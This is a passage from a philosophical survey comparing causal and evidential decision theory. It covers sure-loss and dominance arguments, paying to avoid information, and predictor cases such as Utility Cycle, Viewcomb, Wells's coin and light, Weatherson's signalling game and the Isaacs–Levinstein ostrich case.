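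### Why Spencer does not rely on exploitation

Spencer rejects CDT, but he does not think an agent is irrational merely because someone can lead her into a certain loss. His example changes the contents of the boxes in Newcomb-Insurance and keeps the later bet. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected one-boxing and a debt of $50 if he expected two-boxing. If the agent takes both boxes and bets "accurate", she is certain to lose $15, but if she takes one box and bets "inaccurate", she is certain to gain $25.

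Suppose she starts with even credences about the prediction and thinks it 90% likely to be accurate. The table shows how much each pair of choices is worth to her at stage 1 and then at stage 2, after she has taken the boxes named in that row.

| | Bet "accurate" | Bet "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | −$25, then $55 | $25, then $25 |
| Take both boxes | −$15, then −$15 | $35, then −$45 |

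At stage 1, taking both boxes is worth $10 more whichever bet the agent makes later. At stage 2, betting "accurate" is worth more whichever boxes she has taken. She ends up with −$15, though at both stages she would rather have had the $25. Spencer treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma between her earlier and later selves, and thinks both choices are rational.

He finds no such conflict in Two Rooms. If she thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100, her earlier and later selves both value taking either box at $50, more than the $35 in Room 1. Yet the earlier self avoids the room where she could take a box.

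A causal theorist can resist the Guaranteed Principle by holding that extra options can harm even a rational agent. If it is rational to take a box in Room 2, then rational agents leave that room with nothing most of the time, so they have good reason to prefer $35. Schwarz's example of an agent who should hope *not* to control both of her choices gives this idea some independent support. But the causal theorist must then say that a rational agent in Room 2 should not take the $40, even though she can and knows that she will probably end up with nothing otherwise. That was the original complaint about the Frustrater, so the principle will probably not persuade someone who was untroubled by that case.

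In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon questions the complaint. A risk-averse follower of CDT can take the envelope, because it contains a known sum and the boxes do not. Causal theorists could therefore adopt a version of CDT that allows for risk aversion, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and dismiss the preference for the envelope as a case of it. Solomon grants that risk aversion does not help with every problem for CDT.

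### Valuing present and future acts alike

In Two Rooms, the agent values the same purchase of a risky prize very differently depending on whether she is inside Room 2. Inside, she ignores what her choice of box would indicate and thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $50. Outside, she predicts her own choice as an onlooker would and expects almost nothing from it. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, traces the violation of the Guaranteed Principle to this discrepancy between how causal theorists value present and future acts. He proposes a version of CDT that removes the discrepancy and so respects the principle in Spencer's problem.

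Suppose, for example, that she thinks each box equally likely to hold the $100. If she values her future act of taking a box as she would value a present one, it is worth $50, so she will rank Room 2 above Room 1. This satisfies the principle, but it may not help her much. If she then takes a box once inside, she nearly always ends up with nothing, when the usual version of CDT would have got her $35. Similarly, when the boxes are for sale, a buyer who on Monday values Tuesday's purchase at 50 cents or more will refuse to pay the $0.20. He avoids the certain loss, but he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

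So the revision changes the choice that Spencer considered sensible and keeps the one he considered mistaken. A causal theorist may not mind, since she thinks taking a box was rational. She can at least say that the agent's attitudes at the two stages now agree.

Rothfus also shows that valuing present and future acts alike is not enough to satisfy the Guaranteed Principle in general. One way for the trouble to return is through evidence that the agent gets from her first act. Suppose Room 1 again pays $35, while in Room 2 she can take an envelope containing $40 or a box. The box holds $100 if a 95% reliable predictor expected her to enter Room 2, and is otherwise empty. If she is sure that she will choose Room 1, she thinks the box is only 5% likely to be full. But she knows that, if she entered Room 2, she would become 95% confident that it was full and would take it. Valuing that future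 act by her present credences, as she would a present one, she gets

0.05 × $100 = $5.

She therefore stays with Room 1 and its $35, although Room 2 guarantees $40. She applies the same credences to both acts, but entering the room would change those credences and therefore her choice, just as pressing the button changes which bet the agent wants in Psycho-Insurance.

### Paying $60 to switch

In the cases so far, a follower of CDT pays to avoid a choice she has yet to make. In Utility Cycle, a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, she pays to reverse a choice she has just made. A predictor has put $100 in one of three boxes and a bill for $100 in another.

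| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B | Prediction: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
| Take B | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

The agent names box A, B or C to an assistant. Before fetching it, the assistant offers to let her switch for $60, but only from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A. The prediction is about the box she finally takes. Whichever box that is, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected it and a 10% chance that it expected each of the other two.

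Suppose she named A, and let a be her credence that she will stay with it. Since she can no longer get C, the chance that the predictor expected C is 10% whatever she does. The chance that he expected A is 0.1 + 0.7a, and the chance that he expected B is 0.8 − 0.7a. So

U(stay with A) = −100(0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70

U(switch to B) = 100(0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 − 60 = 70a − 60.

Before the fee, B is better than A by $70, so switching is still better by $10 after the fee, for every value of a. By the same calculation, C is better than B and A is better than C. Under CDT, she should therefore pay to switch, whichever box she named.

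Her credence makes no difference here, so the disputes about how she should deliberate do not help. Foresight does not help either, because every box she might name leads to an offer that she will accept, whereas the buyer who was offered a refund could avoid the fee by not buying a box. After switching, she has an 80% chance of getting nothing from her new box, a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of paying $100. The new box is therefore worth zero on average, and she has lost the $60 fee. According to EDT, each box is worth zero and she should keep the first one.

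Her plan is dominated. If she had named her new box at the start and refused to switch, she would have been $60 better off whatever the prediction was. She doesn't face a sure loss, though, because she is $40 ahead if that box holds the prize.

Gallow also shows that she will pay to have her options offered in a different order. If she pays $60, she can take B or else go on to choose between A and C. If she doesn't pay, she can take A or else go on to choose between B and C. In the first sequence she would take B, because if she refused it she would go on to choose A, which CDT ranks below B. In the second she would take A, because if she refused it she would go on to choose C. So at the start she is in effect choosing between B for $60 and A for nothing, and she pays. She could have had B for nothing by not paying, refusing A and then taking B.

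### Gallow's defence

Gallow rejects the usual version of CDT but thinks its advice in each of these two-way choices is correct. He first answers a charge of incoherence. According to the principle of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding an irrelevant third option to a two-way choice cannot make an impermissible act permissible. In Utility Cycle, each box is impermissible in a two-way choice with one of the others. If even one box is permissible when all three are available, CDT seems to violate the principle.

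Gallow answers that the third box is relevant to the choice between A and B. When only A and B are available, she has reason to prefer B. Adding C gives her a new reason in favour of A, because she prefers A to C and C to B. Gallow therefore holds that a smaller decision counts as part of a larger one only if the added options create no cycle of this kind with the original ones, so the principle does not apply to Utility Cycle. The same restriction also answers the objection that an agent who may pass over A in a three-way choice should be allowed to pass over it when the choice comes in two steps.

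Gallow accepts that none of this saves her the $60. He also denies that causal theorists can excuse the loss by saying that she had less money in front of her, as they do when two-boxers earn less in Newcomb's problem. Someone who was indifferent between the boxes would do better with exactly the same boxes, because she would not pay to switch.

The excuse would work if the assistant had chosen A for her and offered the switch only once. Most people who switched to B would then have faced a prediction of B and would have lost $100 by staying with A, so it would have been worth paying $60 to switch. But in Gallow's case she could have named B herself. To defend her, the causal theorist has to say that naming B would not have left her with B, because she would then have paid to switch to C.

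Gallow calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. In the ordinary version, herders who each graze as many animals as they profitably can may together ruin their pasture. The comparison repeats the control reply, with the agent's earlier and later selves in place of the herders. A resolute agent who planned to keep the first box she named would save the money. But Gallow argues that whether agents should be resolute is a separate question from the dispute between CDT and EDT, because a follower of either theory could answer it either way.

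## Does evidential decision theory avoid such losses?

An evidential agent in Psycho-Insurance does not press the button, takes the bet and expects to gain 40 cents, so the bookmaker cannot be sure of a profit from her. This support for EDT is weaker because evidential agents do waste money over a series of choices in some other cases. Causal theorists designed most of these cases to show that EDT has problems too. In several of them, the problem arises from something the agent could learn before she acts, such as what is in a box.

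### Boxes the agent can see into

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does, because the agent can already see the contents and her choice gives her no further evidence about them. If she sees the million, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the box that contains it. If she sees that this box is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking it alone. But a reliable predictor will have foreseen that she would take both, so evidential agents nearly always find the box empty. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, contrasts them with followers of functional decision theory, a newer theory on which an agent should ask what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output. Followers of this theory take one box even when they can see into both, and they generally find the million there.

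An evidential agent who knew that she was going to face transparent boxes would therefore pay to bind herself to taking one, so that she had no decision left to make when she saw them. If the predictor is 90% reliable, including about whether she binds herself, her prospects are

bound to one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

free to choose, so taking both: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

and she would pay up to $799,000. Before the prediction, a causal agent would pay for this too. After the prediction, but before either agent has seen the boxes, only the evidential agent would still pay, since the causal agent would think she was just giving up $1,000.

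Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a variant called Viewcomb, in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An agent who follows EDT will take both boxes if she looks, whatever she sees, but only the opaque box if she doesn't. With the same figures as before, she would pay up to $799,000 *not* to look.

She is certain to lose the fee, but if it is small she still ends up richer on average than a causal agent, who looks and takes both boxes. Her plan is still dominated by looking and then taking one box anyway, which would have saved her the fee whatever was in the box. Ahmed usually answers dominance arguments by saying that they fail where acts are evidence about the states. That answer doesn't help here, because both plans end in one-boxing and so are equally good evidence that the box is full. She has to defend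 her plan by saying that she could not rely on herself to leave the $1,000 behind once she had looked, which is the control reply that causal theorists give in Newcomb-Insurance.

### Why seeing the boxes changes her preference

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, objects to the change of preference itself. In his example, box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 if a 90% reliable predictor expected Mary to take A alone, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking A alone is worth $9 to her and taking both is worth $2. But she knows in advance that once she learns what is in A, taking both will be worth $1 more to her than taking A alone. Arntzenius thinks that new evidence alone should not change an agent's values in a way she can foresee, so the value she now puts on an act should equal the average of the values she expects to put on it later.

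Suppose Mary thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, so that her credence in the $10 is one half.

| | EDT, before she sees the boxes | Average value after she sees them | CDT, before she sees the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A alone | $9 | $5 | $5 |
| Take both | $2 | $6 | $6 |

An agent who updates properly expects her later credences to equal her present ones on average. Mary's credence in the $10 is 0.5 now and will become 1 or 0 with equal probability. Her credence in the $10 *given that she takes A alone* is 0.9 now, but it will also become 1 or 0, averaging 0.5. EDT uses this conditional credence, so the values it assigns to options change in a predictable direction.

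This requirement is a point in CDT's favour, but a causal agent can meet it and still lose money at the button. With p at 0.3 and a 95% reliable predictor, she thinks she is about 28% likely to press, and she values pressing at 40 cents. Afterwards she will value it at −90 cents if she pressed and at 90 cents if she didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average exactly 40 cents, so she meets the requirement even though she can foresee that she will regret pressing if she presses.

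### Whether free information is always worth having

David Lewis accused EDT of commending an "irrational policy of managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem seems to support him. According to the theorem, an agent never lowers her expected utility by gathering free information before she chooses. But Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that Good's argument starts from a formula that weights each outcome by the agent's credence in the state, regardless of the act. CDT calculates expected utility this way, so an evidential theorist has no reason to accept the theorem in Newcomb's problem.

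Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem is open to doubt even where no predictor is involved. In their example, an unmarked clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 positions. From a glance, the agent learns only that the hand is at its actual position or one of the two next to it. For 60 cents each, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 52, a glance leaves her with 51, 52 and 53, two of which are odd, so she buys the "odd" ticket and loses. Wherever the hand is, she buys the losing ticket in the same way. She can't correct for this, because she doesn't know which three positions her glance has left open. She would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that this account of what she learns is disputed, but they need only show that the theorem depends on something that isn't obvious.

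Under the replacement principle, a rational agent makes her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. An evidential agent in Viewcomb can accept this. Suppose she had a machine that could check the box and follow one instruction if the box was full and another if it was empty. She would gladly use the machine and tell it to take one box in either case. Looking for herself would not give her that choice, because she would then take both boxes.

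### Wells's coin and light

Evidential agents end up richer than causal ones in Viewcomb, so the case cannot show that EDT is bad for the people who follow it. Wells wanted a case in which evidential agents end up poorer and nobody can blame the difference on unequal opportunities. Causal theorists give that explanation when one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) argued that no predictor could richly reward a choice that EDT considers irrational, because EDT recommends the choice as soon as he convinces people that he rewards it. Wells avoids this problem by letting a fair coin determine the prize. If the coin lands heads, a distributor puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box. If it lands tails, he puts in an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets her nothing extra. After the distributor has filled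 the box, a predictor predicts whether she will pay for it and sets a light according to the prediction.

| | Prediction: takes it for free | Prediction: pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Another coin decides |
| Invoice in the box | Another coin decides | Light off |

At stage 1, she can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it. At stage 2, she chooses how to take the box.

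Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidential agent sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the probability that it holds the cheque is only two-thirds. The table also gives the values when the light is off.

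| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

She will pay for the box whatever the light shows. But before she looks, neither choice is evidence about what is in the box. The cheque is 50% likely either way, so paying for the box is worth −$2,000 and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She expects to throw away $3,000 if she looks, and would rather spend $2,000 to prevent this. Having paid the fee, she takes the box for free and can expect to lose $1,000. (Wells shows that she does the same with a predictor who is 99% reliable.)

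A causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed and that paying for the box would cost her $3,000 in either case. She therefore looks at the light and then takes the box for free. Her expected gain is $1,000.

The evidential agent's loss is expected rather than guaranteed. She makes $4,000 if the box holds the cheque and loses $6,000 if it doesn't. She learns nothing between the stages, because she has paid not to look. But her plan is dominated by looking and then taking the box for free, which would have left her $2,000 better off in either state. As in Viewcomb, Ahmed's restriction on dominance doesn't block this argument, because no plan is evidence about how the coin landed.

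### Whether the comparison is fair

One defence of evidential decision theory is that the evidential agent loses money only because she can't bind herself to taking the box for free. Wells replies that causal agents can't bind themselves either, yet they do better, so this inability can't explain the difference.

Causal theorists cannot easily use this reply and also excuse their own agent's loss in Psycho-Insurance. Neither kind of agent can bind herself there, yet an evidential agent expects to gain 40 cents, while a causal agent who presses the button and bets is certain to lose 50 cents. A causal theorist can say that the two agents had different opportunities, because the predictor probably expected only one of them to press. This explains why the causal agent could not have made a profit, but not why she lost money, since she could have had $0 by neither pressing nor betting.

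In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) rejects Wells's argument. He maintains that Wells's example can be read as any of four decision problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each. He also claims to have a case in which causal agents do worse despite having equal opportunities. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's main complaint is that the two agents are not in the same position at stage 1, because one knows she will follow EDT after seeing the light and the other knows she will follow CDT. A causal agent who expected to become an evidentialist before stage 2 would pay the fee too.

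Ahmed is right if each decision is considered on its own. Paying the fee is the better choice for anyone who would otherwise pay for the box. Among people who see that the light is on, those who pay for the box make $3,000 and those who take it for free average $2,667. But Weatherson points out that the same complaint would undermine the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem. The two agents have different beliefs there too, because a one-boxer expects the opaque box to be full and a two-boxer expects it to be empty. An evidential theorist who dismisses Wells's comparison for this reason has to give up an argument that Ahmed considers strong.

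The causal theorist also considers each decision on its own in the insurance cases. If Ahmed can defend EDT in this way, he can hardly object when she defends the dominated plan in Newcomb-Insurance in the same way. This defense helps her less with the button, because pressing it is a mistake at stage 1 by evidential standards, whatever happens later, so she would have to reject those standards as well.

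### Yankees v Red Sox

Arntzenius earlier proposed a simpler case in which evidential agents seem to do worse. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and the agent must bet on one of the teams before each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says that she will win, betting on the Red Sox is worth $2 under EDT and betting on the Yankees is worth $1. If he says that she will lose, the bets are worth −$1 and −$2. The evidential agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. Arntzenius argued that a causal agent ignores the predictor, because what he says is evidence about the game only in combination with her own bet. She always bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

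In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) draw on Michael Dummett's work on belief in backward causation to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also object that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains this second kind of objection. Among people who have learned that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and the others make $1. Among people who have learned that they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and the others lose $2. Betting on the Red Sox looks worse only when the two groups are combined, and an agent who has heard the predictor knows which group she is in.

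Schwarz grants that in this sense evidential agents don't *foreseeably* do worse, but he asks why it is the right sense. It judges an act by its expected return, given the act and everything the agent knows, which is just what EDT tells people to do. He would instead compare people who face the same facts outside their control, but he admits he has no neutral argument for this either. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

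The example's account of the causal agent is also less secure than it looks. Wells shows that a causal agent who has learned that she will lose cannot settle on either bet. If she were confident of betting on the Yankees, she would expect the Red Sox to win and would want to switch, and if she were confident of betting on the Red Sox, she would expect the Yankees to win and would want to switch back. Wells then adds an offer, made before the series begins, to silence the predictor for a small fee. An evidential agent pays the fee, and so does a causal agent, because she can't count on betting on the Yankees if she hears the predictor. So paying to avoid information is not peculiar to EDT.

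In the original version, the evidential agent's loss over the series is expected but not certain, though in any one game she knows before she bets whether she will lose. Her excuse is that she acts on evidence she did not have when the series began. A causal agent who bets in Psycho-Insurance has the same excuse, since she has learned that she pressed, but it does not excuse her pressing in the first place.

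### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson's own example is meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint against Wells. Only the agent sees how a fair coin lands. She then announces "Up" or "Down", and a predictor tries to guess how the coin landed. He has already predicted, with near-perfect accuracy, what she would say after heads and after tails. Her payoffs, in utility, are as follows.

| | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
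|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, anyone should say "Up", and the predictor knows this. After tails, her prospects depend on what he expected her to say.

| After tails | He expected "Up" | He expected "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

If he expected "Up" after both results, he learns nothing useful from her announcement and guesses at random, so she gets the average of the two payoffs. If he expected "Down" after tails, he takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails.

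EDT recommends "Down" because he is almost always right, so she can expect 44 from "Down" and only 34 from "Up". But then her announcement always reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average.

Weatherson compares this with a version of CDT that Gallow defends. In a table like this one, that version chooses the row with the larger total. "Up" totals 74 and "Down" totals 66, so the agent says "Up" after tails too. The predictor therefore learns nothing and has to guess, and the agent's four possible payoffs average 127.

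The evidential agent doesn't lose anything in this game, but her nearly certain gain is 85 smaller, on average, than it could have been. Her plan is not dominated, because if the predictor expected "Down" after tails, saying "Down" pays 4 more than "Up". She learns how the coin landed before she speaks, but so does her rival, and after tails they have the same evidence. Ahmed's complaint that the agents are in different positions therefore doesn't apply. She could still use the control reply. Before the coin landed, she would have paid up to 85 to bind herself to "Up", but by the time she speaks, heads is no longer possible and she can't get the 400.

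Weatherson does not think his case refutes EDT. If the payoff of 400 were reduced to below 60, the evidential agent would be richer on average than the causal agent, though neither theory's advice after tails would change. He concludes that evidential theorists should stop defending their theory on the grounds that its followers end up richer.

Causal theorists also disagree about this game. Both announcements are ratifiable after tails, and best-equilibrium CDT chooses the one with the higher expected payoff, which is "Down". Best-equilibrium CDT, which avoids the Dutch book at the button, therefore earns 42 here, as EDT does. The version of CDT that earns 127 does less well at the button. If an agent expects to take the accuracy bet, pressing pays −$0.50 under either prediction, and not pressing pays −$1.50 or $0.50. The payoffs for each option total −$1.00, so she is indifferent on Weatherson's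 summary of the rule. A one-cent reward for pressing would be enough to make her press and lose 49 cents for certain.

### Paying for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about managing the news but chose a poor example. An agent who pays not to look into Newcomb's box at least prevents herself from making a choice she now hopes she won't make. They describe a case in which the payment doesn't prevent any such choice.

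Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he watches a light in two rounds. In each round it flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if heads. Otherwise it flashes green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later flash is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory after the first round, so he doesn't know which round he is in. But he is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red.

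The easiest way to see the effect of paying is to count the red flashes that 200 such prisoners, 100 after tails and 100 after heads, would see on average.

| | Red flashes after tails | Red flashes after heads | Share of red flashes seen by prisoners who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everyone pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

John has just seen a red flash. His credence that he faces torture is 0.9 given that he doesn't pay and about 0.867 given that he does, so under EDT he should pay. But the kidnappers torture half the prisoners whatever the prisoners do, so under CDT he should keep his dollar. Paying only produces extra red flashes, which make each flash a weaker sign of torture.

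The result depends partly on how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. Some philosophers hold that seeing red "now" should tell John only that he sees red at least once. On that view, paying would not lower his credence in torture, and EDT would not recommend paying. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by having the light flash brightly in one round and dimly in the other, in random order, so that he never has the same experience twice.

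John is certain to lose a dollar each time he sees red, however the coin landed. The control reply doesn't apply, because none of his later choices depends on whether he pays, and he could simply refuse. In this respect the case is less like the insurance cases than like the Adversarial Offer, where a causal agent buys a box that he will immediately think is probably empty. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because it matters whether John actually pays, not what feeling he might notice beforehand.

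Evidential theorists can reply that EDT doesn't deserve to be called ostrich-like. Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's view that the label fits a theory that recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. They agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but they think the label matters less than whether John should pay. An evidential theorist might also require a choice to be ratifiable, which Isaacs and Levinstein concede would plausibly change the verdict. They are wary of this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

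The remaining reply, also used in the Yankees case, is that we should compare occasions on which the agent has the same evidence. Among occasions on which a prisoner sees red, torture is less common for those who pay. This reply is consistent, but much harder to accept here than in the Yankees case. The sports bettor who has learned that she will win really does make an extra dollar by choosing the Red Sox, whereas the payers look better off only because they have paid to have more of the occasions over which the average is taken.

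Isaacs and Levinstein also cite Vincent Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential agents in a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which likewise involves memory loss and uncertainty about the time. So the fact that EDT avoids the Dutch book in Psycho-Insurance does not guarantee that it avoids every Dutch book. A causal agent, however, can face a certain loss at the button even with her memory intact.
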